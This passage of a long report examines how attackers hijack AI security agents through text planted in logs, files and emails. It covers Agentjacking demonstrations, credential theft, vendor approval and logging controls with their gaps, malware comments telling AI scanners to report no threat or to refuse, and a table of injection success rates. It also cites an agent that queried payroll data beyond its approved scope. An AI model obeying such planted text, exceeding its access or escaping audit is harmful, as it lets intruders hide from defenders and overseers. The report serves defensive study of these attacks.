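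The AI Now Institute isn't selling a defence, but it does have a policy position. Its brief advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. The demonstration supports the narrower conclusion that an agent able to run programs on a machine with valuable credentials shouldn't review strangers' code there. It doesn't show that an agent limited to reading code would be equally dangerous, although such an agent might still be tricked into approving a malicious library.

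### From one command to a stolen key

An attacker who can run a program through a hijacked agent may also be able to steal credentials. Tenet Security's account of Agentjacking lists those an attacker could reach on a developer's machine: keys for Amazon's cloud service, access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, and credentials for private code. If the program copies one of these, the attacker can log in directly and no longer needs the agent.

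Long attacks almost never succeed if every step depends on planted text, but an attacker can largely avoid this problem by using the agent once to steal a key. If the theft has a 20% chance of success and the key permits ten further steps, each a direct command that works 99% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.99¹⁰).

The stolen key may not be useful, though. It may have few permissions, expire within the hour, work only from the company's own servers or be a decoy like Thinkst's. The credentials in the Datadog test were for cloud services, and none of these demonstrations is reported to have produced a key to an EDR console or an analyst's login. Cloud credentials can still be very powerful, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

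A hijacked agent may help an attacker steal accounts even if it can only edit settings and can't run software. The attacker could use it to change a company's DNS records and redirect the company's email. Because many online services send password-reset links by email, the attacker might then be able to take over accounts at those services. Multifactor authentication could prevent many of these takeovers, and a company that notices the change can restore the records.

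Whether a hijack leads to credentials depends on where the agent runs and what it can send out. An attacker could trick Nguyen's system into blocking the gateway, but changing a firewall rule doesn't reveal a password. An agent with a command line on an engineer's laptop is a much better target for credential theft, even if the company gave it no role in the SOC. Recovery is also harder after a theft, because turning off the agent doesn't stop someone who has copied its keys. The company has to work out which credentials the agent could reach and revoke them all.

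### What the companies changed

Tenet reported the Agentjacking attack to Sentry on 3 June. According to Forkast, which relies on Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged the findings that day but called the problem "technically not defensible" and declined to fix the root cause. It did add a filter for a specific string in Tenet's test messages. Such a filter would stop a copy of the test, but an attacker could use different text.

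Tenet also reported its findings to Datadog and Cloudflare in June. It told SC Media that it had reported everything and that the problems were fixed before the talk "where fixable". It also said the services acknowledge that they can't fix the underlying weakness at their end. That is plausible, because a firewall log that left out the contents of attacks would be much less useful to human investigators. The services also can't control what a customer's agent does after reading a log.

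Tenet also presented a separate flaw at DEF CON, in Claude Desktop, that Anthropic had fixed before the talk. The application is supposed to restrict where an agent can send data, but a malicious document could get around the restriction. Friendly Fire has no equivalent patch. AI Now told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, but it falls outside their policies for reporting security flaws, and AI Now argues that no change to the models will solve it.

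Customers can also use Tenet's free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, which blocks outgoing network connections by default, requires a person to approve commands and prevents programs from reading credentials. Blocking outgoing connections would prevent the attacker's software from being downloaded or sending stolen keys to the attacker. It wouldn't necessarily prevent the DNS change, which uses a connection to Cloudflare that the customer has deliberately allowed. The tool also instructs the agent to distrust what it reads, but Forkast reports that agents in the Sentry tests ran the planted commands even when given detailed instructions to ignore untrusted data.

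Steve Wilson, an executive at the security company Exabeam, proposes a control outside the model. As Le Fil IA describes it, an agent could propose a specific DNS change but could never approve it. Fixed rules would let through changes the company had defined as safe, and a named person would decide on anything ambiguous or high-impact. IANS goes further and recommends that agents reading logs stay read-only, with no access to DNS or production systems. Cloudflare's managed security service uses a similar division, although the company didn't present it as a reply to Tenet. In October, Cloudflare (2026) described agents that analyse evidence collected by ordinary software and give recommendations to human analysts.

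AI Now doubts that human approval will help much, because people tire of repeated requests and come to trust the machine's judgement. That objection is strongest for coding agents, which may ask someone to approve dozens of commands in an hour. DNS changes are rarer, and they are easier to check because the reviewer can compare the new address with the company's own list of servers without relying on the agent's explanation.

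## Permissions, identities and audit logs in deployed security agents

In these demonstrations, researchers mostly chose what their agents could do. The vendor of a commercial security agent has already decided much of this for the buyer, including which actions need approval, whose identity the agent uses and what gets logged. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google all sell such agents, and their documentation is a better guide than these demonstrations to what an attacker could do with a hijacked agent in an ordinary SOC.

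### What the agents do without asking

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent runs when Defender, the company's security console, raises an alert of a type the agent covers. According to Microsoft, the agent resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms by itself and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the attack as real. Its permissions let it read security data, manage alerts and, if it handles phishing reports, read emails. They don't let it isolate a machine or disable an account.

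An attacker who hijacked this agent could therefore gain little more than a dismissed alert, but that may be all the intruder on the accountant's laptop wants. The alerts the agent covers include those about disabled security tools, tampered logs and suspicious mailbox rules, though some of its coverage is still in preview. Octo Tempest's intrusions could have set off such alerts.

In its general description of Security Copilot, the product family that includes this agent, Microsoft says that agents' actions require "an appropriate user or administrator approval". Resolving a false alarm evidently doesn't need that approval. In notes on six agents then in preview, Microsoft wrote that none of them took irreversible actions, and gave changing an alert's status as an example of an action that is easily reversed. An analyst can reopen an alert in seconds, but only with some reason to look at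 it again, and by then the intruder may have copied the data.

Microsoft's newer product, Perception, coordinates teams of agents and reaches further. It left preview in November, though *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists its integrations as still in preview. Microsoft (2026) says Perception's Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. The Attack Investigation Agent reconstructs what an intruder did and recommends a response, such as isolating a device or containing an account. Perception asks for approval before critical actions, so an attacker who misled the investigation agent with planted text should gain no more than a bad recommendation, which a person would still have to accept.

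Microsoft also announced vulnerability shielding that month, a preview feature that puts temporary protections on systems with known flaws (*Ignite 2026*, 2026). It is on by default and applies controls during an attack without waiting for a person. Microsoft says it uses AI to analyze threat intelligence and the customer's own environment. Whether an attacker could steer it would depend on how much text written by outsiders it reads.

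CrowdStrike's assistant, Charlotte AI, takes no automated response actions by default, but customers can set particular actions to run autonomously or to wait for approval. The same text planted by an attacker could therefore lead the assistant to give bad advice at one company and to isolate a server from the network at another.

Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that runs searches, decides whether an alert is real, explains its verdict and leaves remediation to a person. For containment, Google pairs agents with fixed playbooks and promises that analysts keep control of high-impact actions, according to Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations*. TechInformed notes that Google's announcement gave no detailed criteria for which containment steps need approval.

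Another Google agent, which handles detection engineering, does make changes. It checks whether a customer's rules would catch a newly identified threat, and writes and installs new rules where they wouldn't (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps*). Because the agent starts from threat intelligence, an attacker trying to hijack it would probably have to get text into material that defenders treat as intelligence, which is harder than getting text into a log by failing a login. A badly written rule could flood analysts with false alarms, but adding one wouldn't by itself stop the existing rules from working.

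There seems to be no good public survey of how many security teams let agents respond without approval. Microsoft's 80% is the share of alerts its agent can triage, and Google has disclosed how many alerts its agent handled, but neither figure shows how often customers let an agent isolate a machine unattended. With the default settings, most hijacks of these products would probably produce a wrong verdict or recommendation, but customers can change those settings.

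The approval rules have also had little public testing. In August, when the preview was only days old, United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) observed that Microsoft had documented approvals and audit trails but had published no record of how they work when someone manipulates an agent. Microsoft tests Security Copilot against prompt injection and reports "strong protection rates" in its product description, but it gives no figure to compare with the laboratory results.

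### Whose name is on the action

Customers setting up Microsoft's triage agent choose between two kinds of identity for it. The recommended one is an Agent ID, which Entra, Microsoft's identity platform, creates specifically for an AI agent. The other is an existing user account, whose access and permissions the agent inherits. At the time of Microsoft's overview, only agents built by Microsoft could have a dedicated identity.

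Whether an agent has its own identity or uses a person's account affects what an attacker gains by stealing that person's credentials. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent*, a guide to a related product, recommends a dedicated identity because it separates the agent's permissions from any administrator's credentials, which limits the damage if someone steals the administrator's account. If the agent shares a person's account, an attacker who steals that account also gets the agent's access.

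Some companies may still be running the triage agent through an analyst's account without having thought about it recently. The agent grew out of an earlier Phishing Triage Agent, which ran in the context of a connected user, and Microsoft says that existing configurations carry over automatically to the expanded agent.

A dedicated identity also has limits that a user account lacks. Entra blocks agents from many high-privilege roles, and even an administrator can't consent to those permissions for an agent. A hijacked agent is therefore unlikely to let attackers repeat the attack on Stryker, in which the intruders reportedly created a new Global Administrator. An agent running under an ordinary user account might lack this protection, because that account can hold any role the company can give a person.

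Compass Security (2026) found that an Entra agent can log in as itself and act autonomously, act on behalf of a signed-in user, or use a user account of its own. The credentials belong to a "blueprint", a template from which a company creates agents, while the permissions belong to each individual agent. Someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent made from it, whereas an attacker who plants text would have to hijack those agents one at a time.

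According to CrowdStrike's datasheet, Charlotte AI keeps data and actions within the user's permissions. An attacker who instructs it from a junior analyst's stolen account should therefore get only that analyst's access. The customer still has to decide what an agent may do when an alert, rather than a user, starts it.

### When the agent reaches further than the analyst

Single sign-on can give an analyst, and anyone who steals the analyst's account, much the same reach as an agent that connects previously separate tools. People who worry about hijacked agents often point to those connections, and Microsoft (2026) itself warns that agents chain actions across systems while no single person approves each step.

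An analyst usually has wider reach than Microsoft's triage agent. The agent handles only the kinds of alert on its list, while an analyst with permission to manage alerts can close others too. Microsoft also tells customers to give the people who monitor the agent permissions equal to or higher than the agent's own. If a company follows this advice, the containment argument holds for its triage agent, because anyone who steals a supervisor's account can already do everything the agent can.

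Analysts can also teach the agent. If an analyst disagrees with its verdict on an email alert, they can write an explanation, which the agent can store as a lesson and apply to similar alerts. Microsoft's example is a note that emails from a certain address come from the company's training supplier and shouldn't count as phishing unless they link to malware. A thief using an account allowed to give feedback could add a lesson that leads the agent to clear later phishing emails, and the lesson would remain after a password reset. The product checks that a lesson is relevant and doesn't contradict earlier ones, records who submitted it, and lets a Security Administrator reject it. Microsoft presents the limits on who may give feedback as its safeguard against poisoned memory, but while they block outsiders, they don't stop someone logged in as an authorised analyst.

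In some companies, the agent can still have wider reach than an analyst's account. Many companies use privileged identity management, which gives staff a powerful role for a limited time when they request it, sometimes with a colleague's approval. A thief who takes over an analyst's account may therefore find that no powerful role is active. Microsoft's triage agent can't use privileged identity management if it runs under a user account, because the system doesn't support long-term background operations. The agent's permissions are therefore always available, and Microsoft recommends giving its account a long expiry date so that it doesn't stop working. This agent's permissions are modest, but a customer who built an agent that could isolate machines would face the same trade-off between continuous operation and time-limited access, with a much greater risk of harm.

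An agent can also have more access than its users because it kept excessive permissions from a trial. In *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, Patel (2025) describes an agent at a large, unnamed financial firm that queried personnel and payroll data during a phishing investigation. It was trying to collect everything relevant about an employee, but nobody had approved that scope. An analyst might not have been able to open those records. Patel says that early pilots tend to give agents broad roles that companies rarely revisit.

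Microsoft's triage and investigation agents can now analyze signals from some other vendors as well as its own products. For an attacker, this mostly adds places to plant text. An agent that reads another vendor's alerts can be misled by them even if it can't change that vendor's settings. The range of harmful actions it can take grows only if the company also connects it to tools that can act.

An agent's connections across tools are therefore most useful to an outsider or an attacker who has stolen a junior analyst's account. They add much less for an attacker with a senior analyst's account, because that analyst's roles probably cover the same tools.

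### What disappears when nobody logs in

Alerts for a new device, an unlikely location or a stolen session commonly expose a stolen account by detecting differences between the thief's login and the owner's. A hijacked agent gives these alerts nothing to detect because it still authenticates as usual, from its usual servers, with a token that nobody has copied.

Off-hours activity is also a weaker sign of compromise for an agent that starts whenever an alert arrives than for an analyst's account, because the agent can normally run at any hour. Patel recommends watching agents for such activity, which makes sense for an assistant that works only when an analyst asks it a question. Speed is no better a clue, because agents are meant to work fast.

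Defenders are also used to automated responses. Since 2023, Microsoft's attack disruption feature has automatically isolated machines, disabled accounts and blocked addresses during attacks. An analyst who sees that a laptop was taken offline at 3 a.m., with no colleague's name on the action, may reasonably assume that the system was responding correctly to an attack.

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports on about 16.9 million SOC alerts, of which AI tools and agents triggered about 73,000. Roughly 15 of those (0.02%) were real attacks, while 94.1% were noise. Most came from ordinary uses, such as coding agents opening shells and reading stored credentials, so the figures aren't specific to security agents. They do suggest that an analyst could easily learn to ignore an alert that an agent did something strange.

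Other signals survive because they concern the action itself:

- The target may be wrong for the incident, such as a file server that appears in none of the evidence about a phishing email.
- The sequence may be unusual. An agent that normally searches a machine's records before isolating it might skip the search.
- The evidence may not support the action. Nguyen's check on the source of each detail would catch some of these cases.
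- Several unrelated alerts may end in the same action or contain similar wording.

An agent may be easier to monitor in this way than a person, because it does a narrower job. Someone who handles phishing reports in the morning and server faults in the afternoon has no simple pattern, while a triage agent that requested an isolation would stand out. This works best when the agent has its own identity, because if it shares an analyst's account, the analyst's varied work becomes part of the pattern.

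Microsoft has started to sell controls based on this idea. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026) announced features in October for containing agents that have become risky. The features assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, require a person to intervene or shut it down, according to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026). These controls could stop a hijacked agent that behaves strangely. They would be less likely to stop one that closes an alert, since closing alerts is most of what a triage agent does.

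Detection depends more on what an action disrupts than on whether a person logged in. An isolated domain controller attracts attention whoever ordered it, because people can't log in. A wrongly dismissed alert causes no outage or complaint, and it sits among all the correct dismissals. Suppose an agent dismisses 1,000 alerts a day as false alarms and a person rechecks 50 of them at random. A single dismissal caused by an attacker has a 95% chance of escaping the recheck. If the intruder needs ten dismissals, the chance that all of them escape is about 60% (0.95¹⁰), so random checks are better at catching a long operation than a short one. A company could catch more of them by reviewing alerts whose evidence contains text that reads like an instruction or an excuse.

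A thief using an analyst's account can also close alerts, but analysts close far fewer than agents do, and a colleague may ask why a particular alert was closed. The claim that hijacked actions pass for routine automation is therefore strongest for closing alerts and weak for disruptive actions against important machines.

### What the logs keep

Vendors respond to many of these worries by promising to log everything. Perception's product page says that every agent action is logged and auditable, and Charlotte AI's tools for building agents include execution traces and audit logs. Google's permissions system lets customers audit actions in its security platform through Cloud Audit Logs, according to Google Cloud's *Permissions for the Chronicle API*. An investigator needs to know what each log entry contains.

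For each alert, Microsoft's triage agent records its verdict, a written explanation, the evidence it identified as important and a diagram of its steps. It assigns the alert to itself and adds an "Agent" tag to the incident so analysts can find its work. Microsoft says the agent's decisions also go to Purview, the company's system for audit and compliance records.

Purview's general audit log holds administrators' changes and metadata about each activity, such as when someone submitted a prompt. The text of prompts and responses is available only through a separate Purview product for monitoring AI use, which the company has to set up. Purview logs Security Copilot activity only if an administrator turns logging on. Without it, a company would still have the agent's explanations in Defender, but could lack other records an investigator would want.

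Records for agents that customers build in Microsoft's Copilot Studio are split in a similar way. The audit log holds an identifier for the conversation but not its text, which the monitoring product "attempts to retrieve". Microsoft also acknowledged that the diagram of steps for the six preview agents gave each step's title, status, duration and time but did not describe in depth what the agent did. An investigator could see that an agent had summarised its findings but might not learn which log line had changed its conclusion.

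The planted text is normally in the original log, which may be deleted before the record of what the agent did. Purview keeps audit records for 180 days by default, while the built-in storage for Defender data, which Microsoft offered in preview in November, lasts 90 days. If a company relied on both defaults and discovered an intrusion after four months, it could find the record that its agent had dismissed an alert but not the text that led to the dismissal. Companies can keep either type of data for longer, and those that let agents close alerts have a good reason to.

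Investigators also need to read the agent's explanation carefully, because a hijacked agent may give the attacker's false evidence as its own reason, as Sentry's agent did in Tenet's test. They can check what the agent actually read in the record of its searches, which ordinary software keeps.

It can be hard to tell people's decisions from agents' decisions in audit logs. Perception's sessions record recommendations, approvals and human interventions, so they can show that an analyst approved an isolation the agent proposed. Patel says many companies don't record whether a step was suggested by AI, started by a person or fully automatic, and recommends labeling every action this way.

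### Entries that never appeared

Microsoft's logs have had gaps in products related to its security agents. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for office documents, could read a file without leaving a proper record. When Copilot summarised a document, the audit log normally showed that Copilot had opened the file. If the user asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, the log contained only an empty entry, according to heise online's article *AI assistant*.

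Korman found the gap by accident while testing a feature that depended on the log, and Pistachio warned that it could therefore occur by chance in any company using the product. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem about a year earlier. According to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*, Microsoft fixed the problem on 17 August 2025 and rated it "important" but chose not to notify customers, so companies weren't warned that their earlier logs might be incomplete.

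The flaw matters for hijacks because the record apparently depended on how the assistant answered. An attacker who influences a model's output may also influence a log that takes its contents from that output. A record made by the software that fetches the file avoids this problem because it exists before the model generates anything.

Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, also found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log certain changes to how customers shared, published and authenticated their agents, including some changes to the logging settings themselves. This gap would have helped an attacker with a stolen administrator account more than one who hijacked an agent by planting text, since an agent doesn't normally have permission to reconfigure itself.

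Both gaps are closed, and neither case involved a security agent dismissing an alert or isolating a machine, but they are still reasons to test the logs before relying on them. A company can give its agent a few harmless tasks and check that every search and action appears in the documented place.

### One isolation, ordered two ways

Suppose an attacker wants to take a company's file server offline. The company's security agent has its own identity and can isolate machines without approval, an option CrowdStrike gives its customers. The attacker could steal the account of an analyst with isolation rights, or plant text that leads the agent to attribute an attack to the file server. Either way the server loses its connections, but the logs would record the isolation under the analyst's identity in the first case and the agent's in the second.

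| | Stolen analyst account | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A sign-in from the thief's address and device, perhaps with an alert | The agent's usual authentication from its usual servers |
| Before the command | Possibly nothing | An alert that started the agent, then its searches |
| The command | Isolation under the analyst's name | Isolation under the agent's identity |
| Reason given | Whatever the thief typed, if anything | A full explanation, which may repeat the false evidence |
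| The attacker's own words | None needed | In the log that the agent read, until the log expires |

When an attacker uses a stolen account, the analyst's denial and the unfamiliar sign-in both point to a thief. A hijacked agent's record may at first look like a competent investigation that reached the wrong conclusion. The investigator has to go back to the logs the agent searched, find the entry that implicated the file server, and work out who could have written it. That takes longer, but there is often more evidence to examine, because a thief using a stolen account may have left only a login and a command.

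If the agent had been running under the analyst's account, some entries in the two columns would be the same. The log would show the isolation under the analyst's name although the analyst had done nothing, and the investigator would need the source of the connection to tell whether a thief or the agent had sent the command.

Someone has to release the server in both cases. To remove the thief, the company disables the account, ends its sessions, and resets the password and the second factor. It also has to look for anything the thief created to get back in, such as an API key, and for any lesson the thief taught an agent. The analyst can then return to work with the same permissions.

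Replacing the agent's credentials would not help, because the attacker never had them. The agent would log in with its new key, read the same text and possibly isolate the server again. Datadog Security Labs describes how to disable or delete an agent identity after a compromise. Disabling it would stop further actions, but the company would still have to find the planted text, check whether the same source left more, and change what the agent is allowed to do before restarting it. Microsoft provides a pause button for its triage agent. Pausing suits an investigation better than removing the agent, which deletes all its stored feedback.

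Shutting down a hijacked agent can disrupt alert triage in a way that suspending one analyst's account doesn't. If the agent triages most of a company's alerts, that work would return to human analysts, and there may no longer be enough of them to do it. An intruder already inside the network could benefit from the backlog even after the defenders had discovered the hijack.

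## What real attackers have tried against defensive AI

Real attackers have been writing messages to defensive AI since at least 2025, and most known examples come from malware. Security teams increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. Software puts a file's code and readable text into a prompt, and the model explains what the program does or judges whether it is malicious. A malware author can address that model in a code comment, which the computer skips when the program runs.

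Planted text can mislead a file scanner for the same reason it can mislead a full security agent. The scanner only gives verdicts, but those verdicts may decide whether malware gets through.

### Requests for a clean verdict

The earliest example catalogued by Talos, Cisco's threat research group, is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker a remote command line on the victim's computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that the script only does harmless arithmetic and needs no analysis. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) points out that the script contains no such arithmetic, so a model that read the code could tell the comment was false.

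Google has reported attackers using FRUITSHELL. In the 15 months after the script first appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs, Talos found FRUITSHELL's comment copied word for word in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL.

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal a Windows program named Skynet by its author. The program contained instructions for an AI model analyzing it to forget its previous instructions and report that it found no malware. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, did not follow the planted instructions and continued their analysis. The program seemed unfinished, since it only displayed on the screen the data it collected and didn't send it to anyone. Check Point Research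 reported no victims and could only guess why the author had included the text.

Skynet's order resembles the crude orders that never worked in Pandey and Bhujang's experiments, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a more plausible message would work.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes a scam page that the research group Unit 42 discovered. The page contained hidden text meant to persuade AI systems that review advertisements to approve it.

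### Attempts to stop the analysis

Several attacks found in 2026 try to stop the model from reaching any verdict. One is in macOS.Gaslight, Mac malware uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May. It gives attackers a remote command line and can steal browser data and the file where macOS stores passwords. It also contains 38 fake system messages reporting problems such as an expired session, a full disk or low memory. They imitate the format used by the software around a model, so the model may mistake them for real errors. According to SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), the aim is to make an AI analyst abandon its work, cut it short or refuse to continue.

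SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, attributes the program with high confidence to North Korea-aligned attackers. Apple's built-in malware scanner detects it with a rule from a family that SentinelLABS links to North Korean activity. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it, and doesn't report any victims or any test of the fake messages. In late June, the pattern-matching engines on VirusTotal still didn't detect the program, but this isn't evidence that the messages worked, because they were written for language models.

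Other attackers try to trigger a model's safety rules. In June 2026, a campaign called Hades spread malicious packages through PyPI, a public library of Python code. SecurityWeek dates the campaign's second wave to 8 June and reports at least 29 affected packages. Many packages carried a script that steals developers' credentials. The script opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions. The comment also includes text about nuclear and biological weapons, according to *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026). A model that refuses to discuss those subjects might stop before it reaches the malicious code.

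Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* calls the comment in the script "not a magical bypass", because scanners that match patterns or watch a program's behaviour still work. Socket doesn't report testing the comment on a model. Its AI scanner identified one malicious package from the campaign, but that package didn't include the script.

The security company ESET found a shorter version of the same trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine and named it GuardBreaker. A Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a script meant to install the group's malware. The group usually targets transport and energy, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (August 2026). It has also passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military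 intelligence.

This is the clearest example of an established group using planted text against a chosen target. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, much as the group's other recent attacks checked for common analysis tools. ESET doesn't report whether the target had such a system, or whether the comment would have stopped one.

A refusal is at least plausible, because commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack log even though nobody had planted text to make them refuse. The trick then works if the software around the model lets unexamined files through. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks, in which case the comment could make the script more likely to receive attention.

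ESET also describes a malicious JavaScript package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before its harmful code, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can process at once. This attack doesn't depend on the model obeying or refusing anything.

### How often the text hides an attack

Talos has the broadest test results for real malware, covering 84 samples from four families collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Even the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of test runs, though that is far better than Skynet did.

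Talos tracks the 84 samples with CAIRN, a toolkit for finding malware that involves AI, which *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presented in September. Because CAIRN searches for text addressed to models, the samples don't show what share of all malware contains such text.

Yusuke Nakajima, of the Japanese company NTT DATA, tested something closer to a security agent and described it in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026. The agent investigates compromised computers through Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from many machines and running commands on them. The attacker controls one Windows machine and plants text in a record that the agent will collect. The text instructs the agent to report that it found no threat.

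Nakajima tried four models with four versions of the analyst's request, running each combination 50 times. The table shows how often the planted text hid the attack.

| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
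| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

The wording of the analyst's request could matter more than the choice of model. The same attack text never fooled Qwen3 when the analyst required a fixed answer format, but fooled it every time when the analyst asked for a brief review. An attacker who can't see the request therefore has little idea whether the text will work.

Nakajima says the fixed format left the model less room to change its answer. Pandey and Bhujang had earlier found that restricting a model to fixed answers added no benefit once log fields were marked as untrusted, so how well the defence works may depend on the task and the attack. All four models Nakajima tested date from 2025, and newer ones could behave differently.

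### Why attackers try to blind AI

None of the real malware described here contains instructions for a model to isolate a machine or disable an account. Nakajima's demonstrations suggest this is because making an agent act is harder than making it overlook an attack. Nakajima only had to inject a request for a clean report to hide an attack, but text that made the agent run commands had to name the right Velociraptor function and look like part of a forensic investigation. The agent was more likely to recognise a direct order to run the attacker's program as an injection, so Nakajima used a less direct sequence of steps.

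The agent also needs permission to run the commands. Velociraptor's investigator role, which Nakajima considers sufficient for most investigations, blocks the command-running attacks but not the hiding attack. Nakajima measured success rates only for the hiding attack, so the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of attack is unmeasured.

A malware author often doesn't know which product will scan the file or what tools that product has. But any scanner has to produce an answer, so a comment in the file that requests a clean verdict or provokes a refusal could work on many products. An intruder who has stolen an EDR administrator's login can exempt a hacking tool from detection much more reliably, but only at that administrator's company, while a comment reaches every victim along with the malware. Socket counted 471 malicious releases across 143 packages in the wider campaign that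 included Hades, though not all of them carried the comment.

Adding a comment takes an attacker almost no effort, especially if they copy an existing one. If the model ignores it, the scanner examines the malware as usual. But the comment has to be readable to affect the model, so defenders can search for it and use it to find the malware. Fetterman notes that such text is always detectable for this reason.

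A malware author may lose only one copy of the program if the comment fails, but the intruder on the accountant's laptop risks the whole intrusion by planting text in the company's logs.

The lack of commands in these examples may also reflect where researchers look. People upload malware to VirusTotal, where many security companies can study it. Attackers who know an agent's tools have good reason to tailor their text to it, but that text would stay in the target company's private logs, where researchers who collect malware would probably never see it.

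### The missing public case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker hijacking a security agent that could take response actions. Press coverage of agent hijacks is mostly about researchers' demonstrations, such as Tenet's Ghostjacking. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets ranged from a browser agent to an agent's stored memory.

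Outsiders do plant instructions for agents other than security agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes reports from Google and the security company Forcepoint on instructions hidden in the text of ordinary web pages. The instructions target web-browsing agents, which usually have no access to a company's security tools.

Attackers may not have needed to hijack security agents yet. They can already buy access to security consoles, and Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. There may also be few suitable targets, because the main commercial agents have cautious default settings. An attacker could take a server offline through an agent only if the company had given the agent that power.

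Hijacks may also have happened without becoming public. A company could mistake one for an ordinary error or no longer have the log that contained the planted text. A company that did find the cause might keep it private to avoid advertising a weakness it couldn't fix.

The lack of a public case is therefore stronger evidence against hijacks that disrupt systems than against hijacks that dismiss alerts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers had hijacked agents 20 times to dismiss alerts, and each hijack had an independent 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of no public case would be 36% (0.95²⁰). If the 20 hijacks had instead taken important servers offline, and each had a 30% chance of becoming public, the chance of no public case would be below 0.1% (0.7²⁰). So disruptive hijacks are probably still rare, but attackers could have made agents dismiss a fair number of alerts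 without anyone outside the affected companies knowing.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals are preparing to use injection more widely. In July 2026, Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month. Human readers can't see the instructions, which may be written in white text on a white background, but an AI assistant that processes the message can still read them.

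Most of the examples are designed to steal data. In one, a calendar invitation contains text disguised as a meeting agenda and meant to make an assistant upload files to the attacker. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the calendar might read the text without the victim doing anything.

These advertisements are good evidence that criminals think they can sell injection tools, but they do little to show that the tools work. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDF files as intended. It gives no success rates and identifies no victims. The security company Sophos reviewed other AI tools advertised to criminals, but it also didn't check whether they worked as the sellers claimed.

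The tools Proofpoint describes target office assistants, but some could be adapted to attack a SOC. Microsoft's triage agent reads emails that employees report as phishing, so a tool that hides text in emails can already get text to it. An attacker who bought one would need different text, perhaps a false explanation of why the email is legitimate. That could help a phishing email escape notice, but it wouldn't let the attacker isolate a machine.
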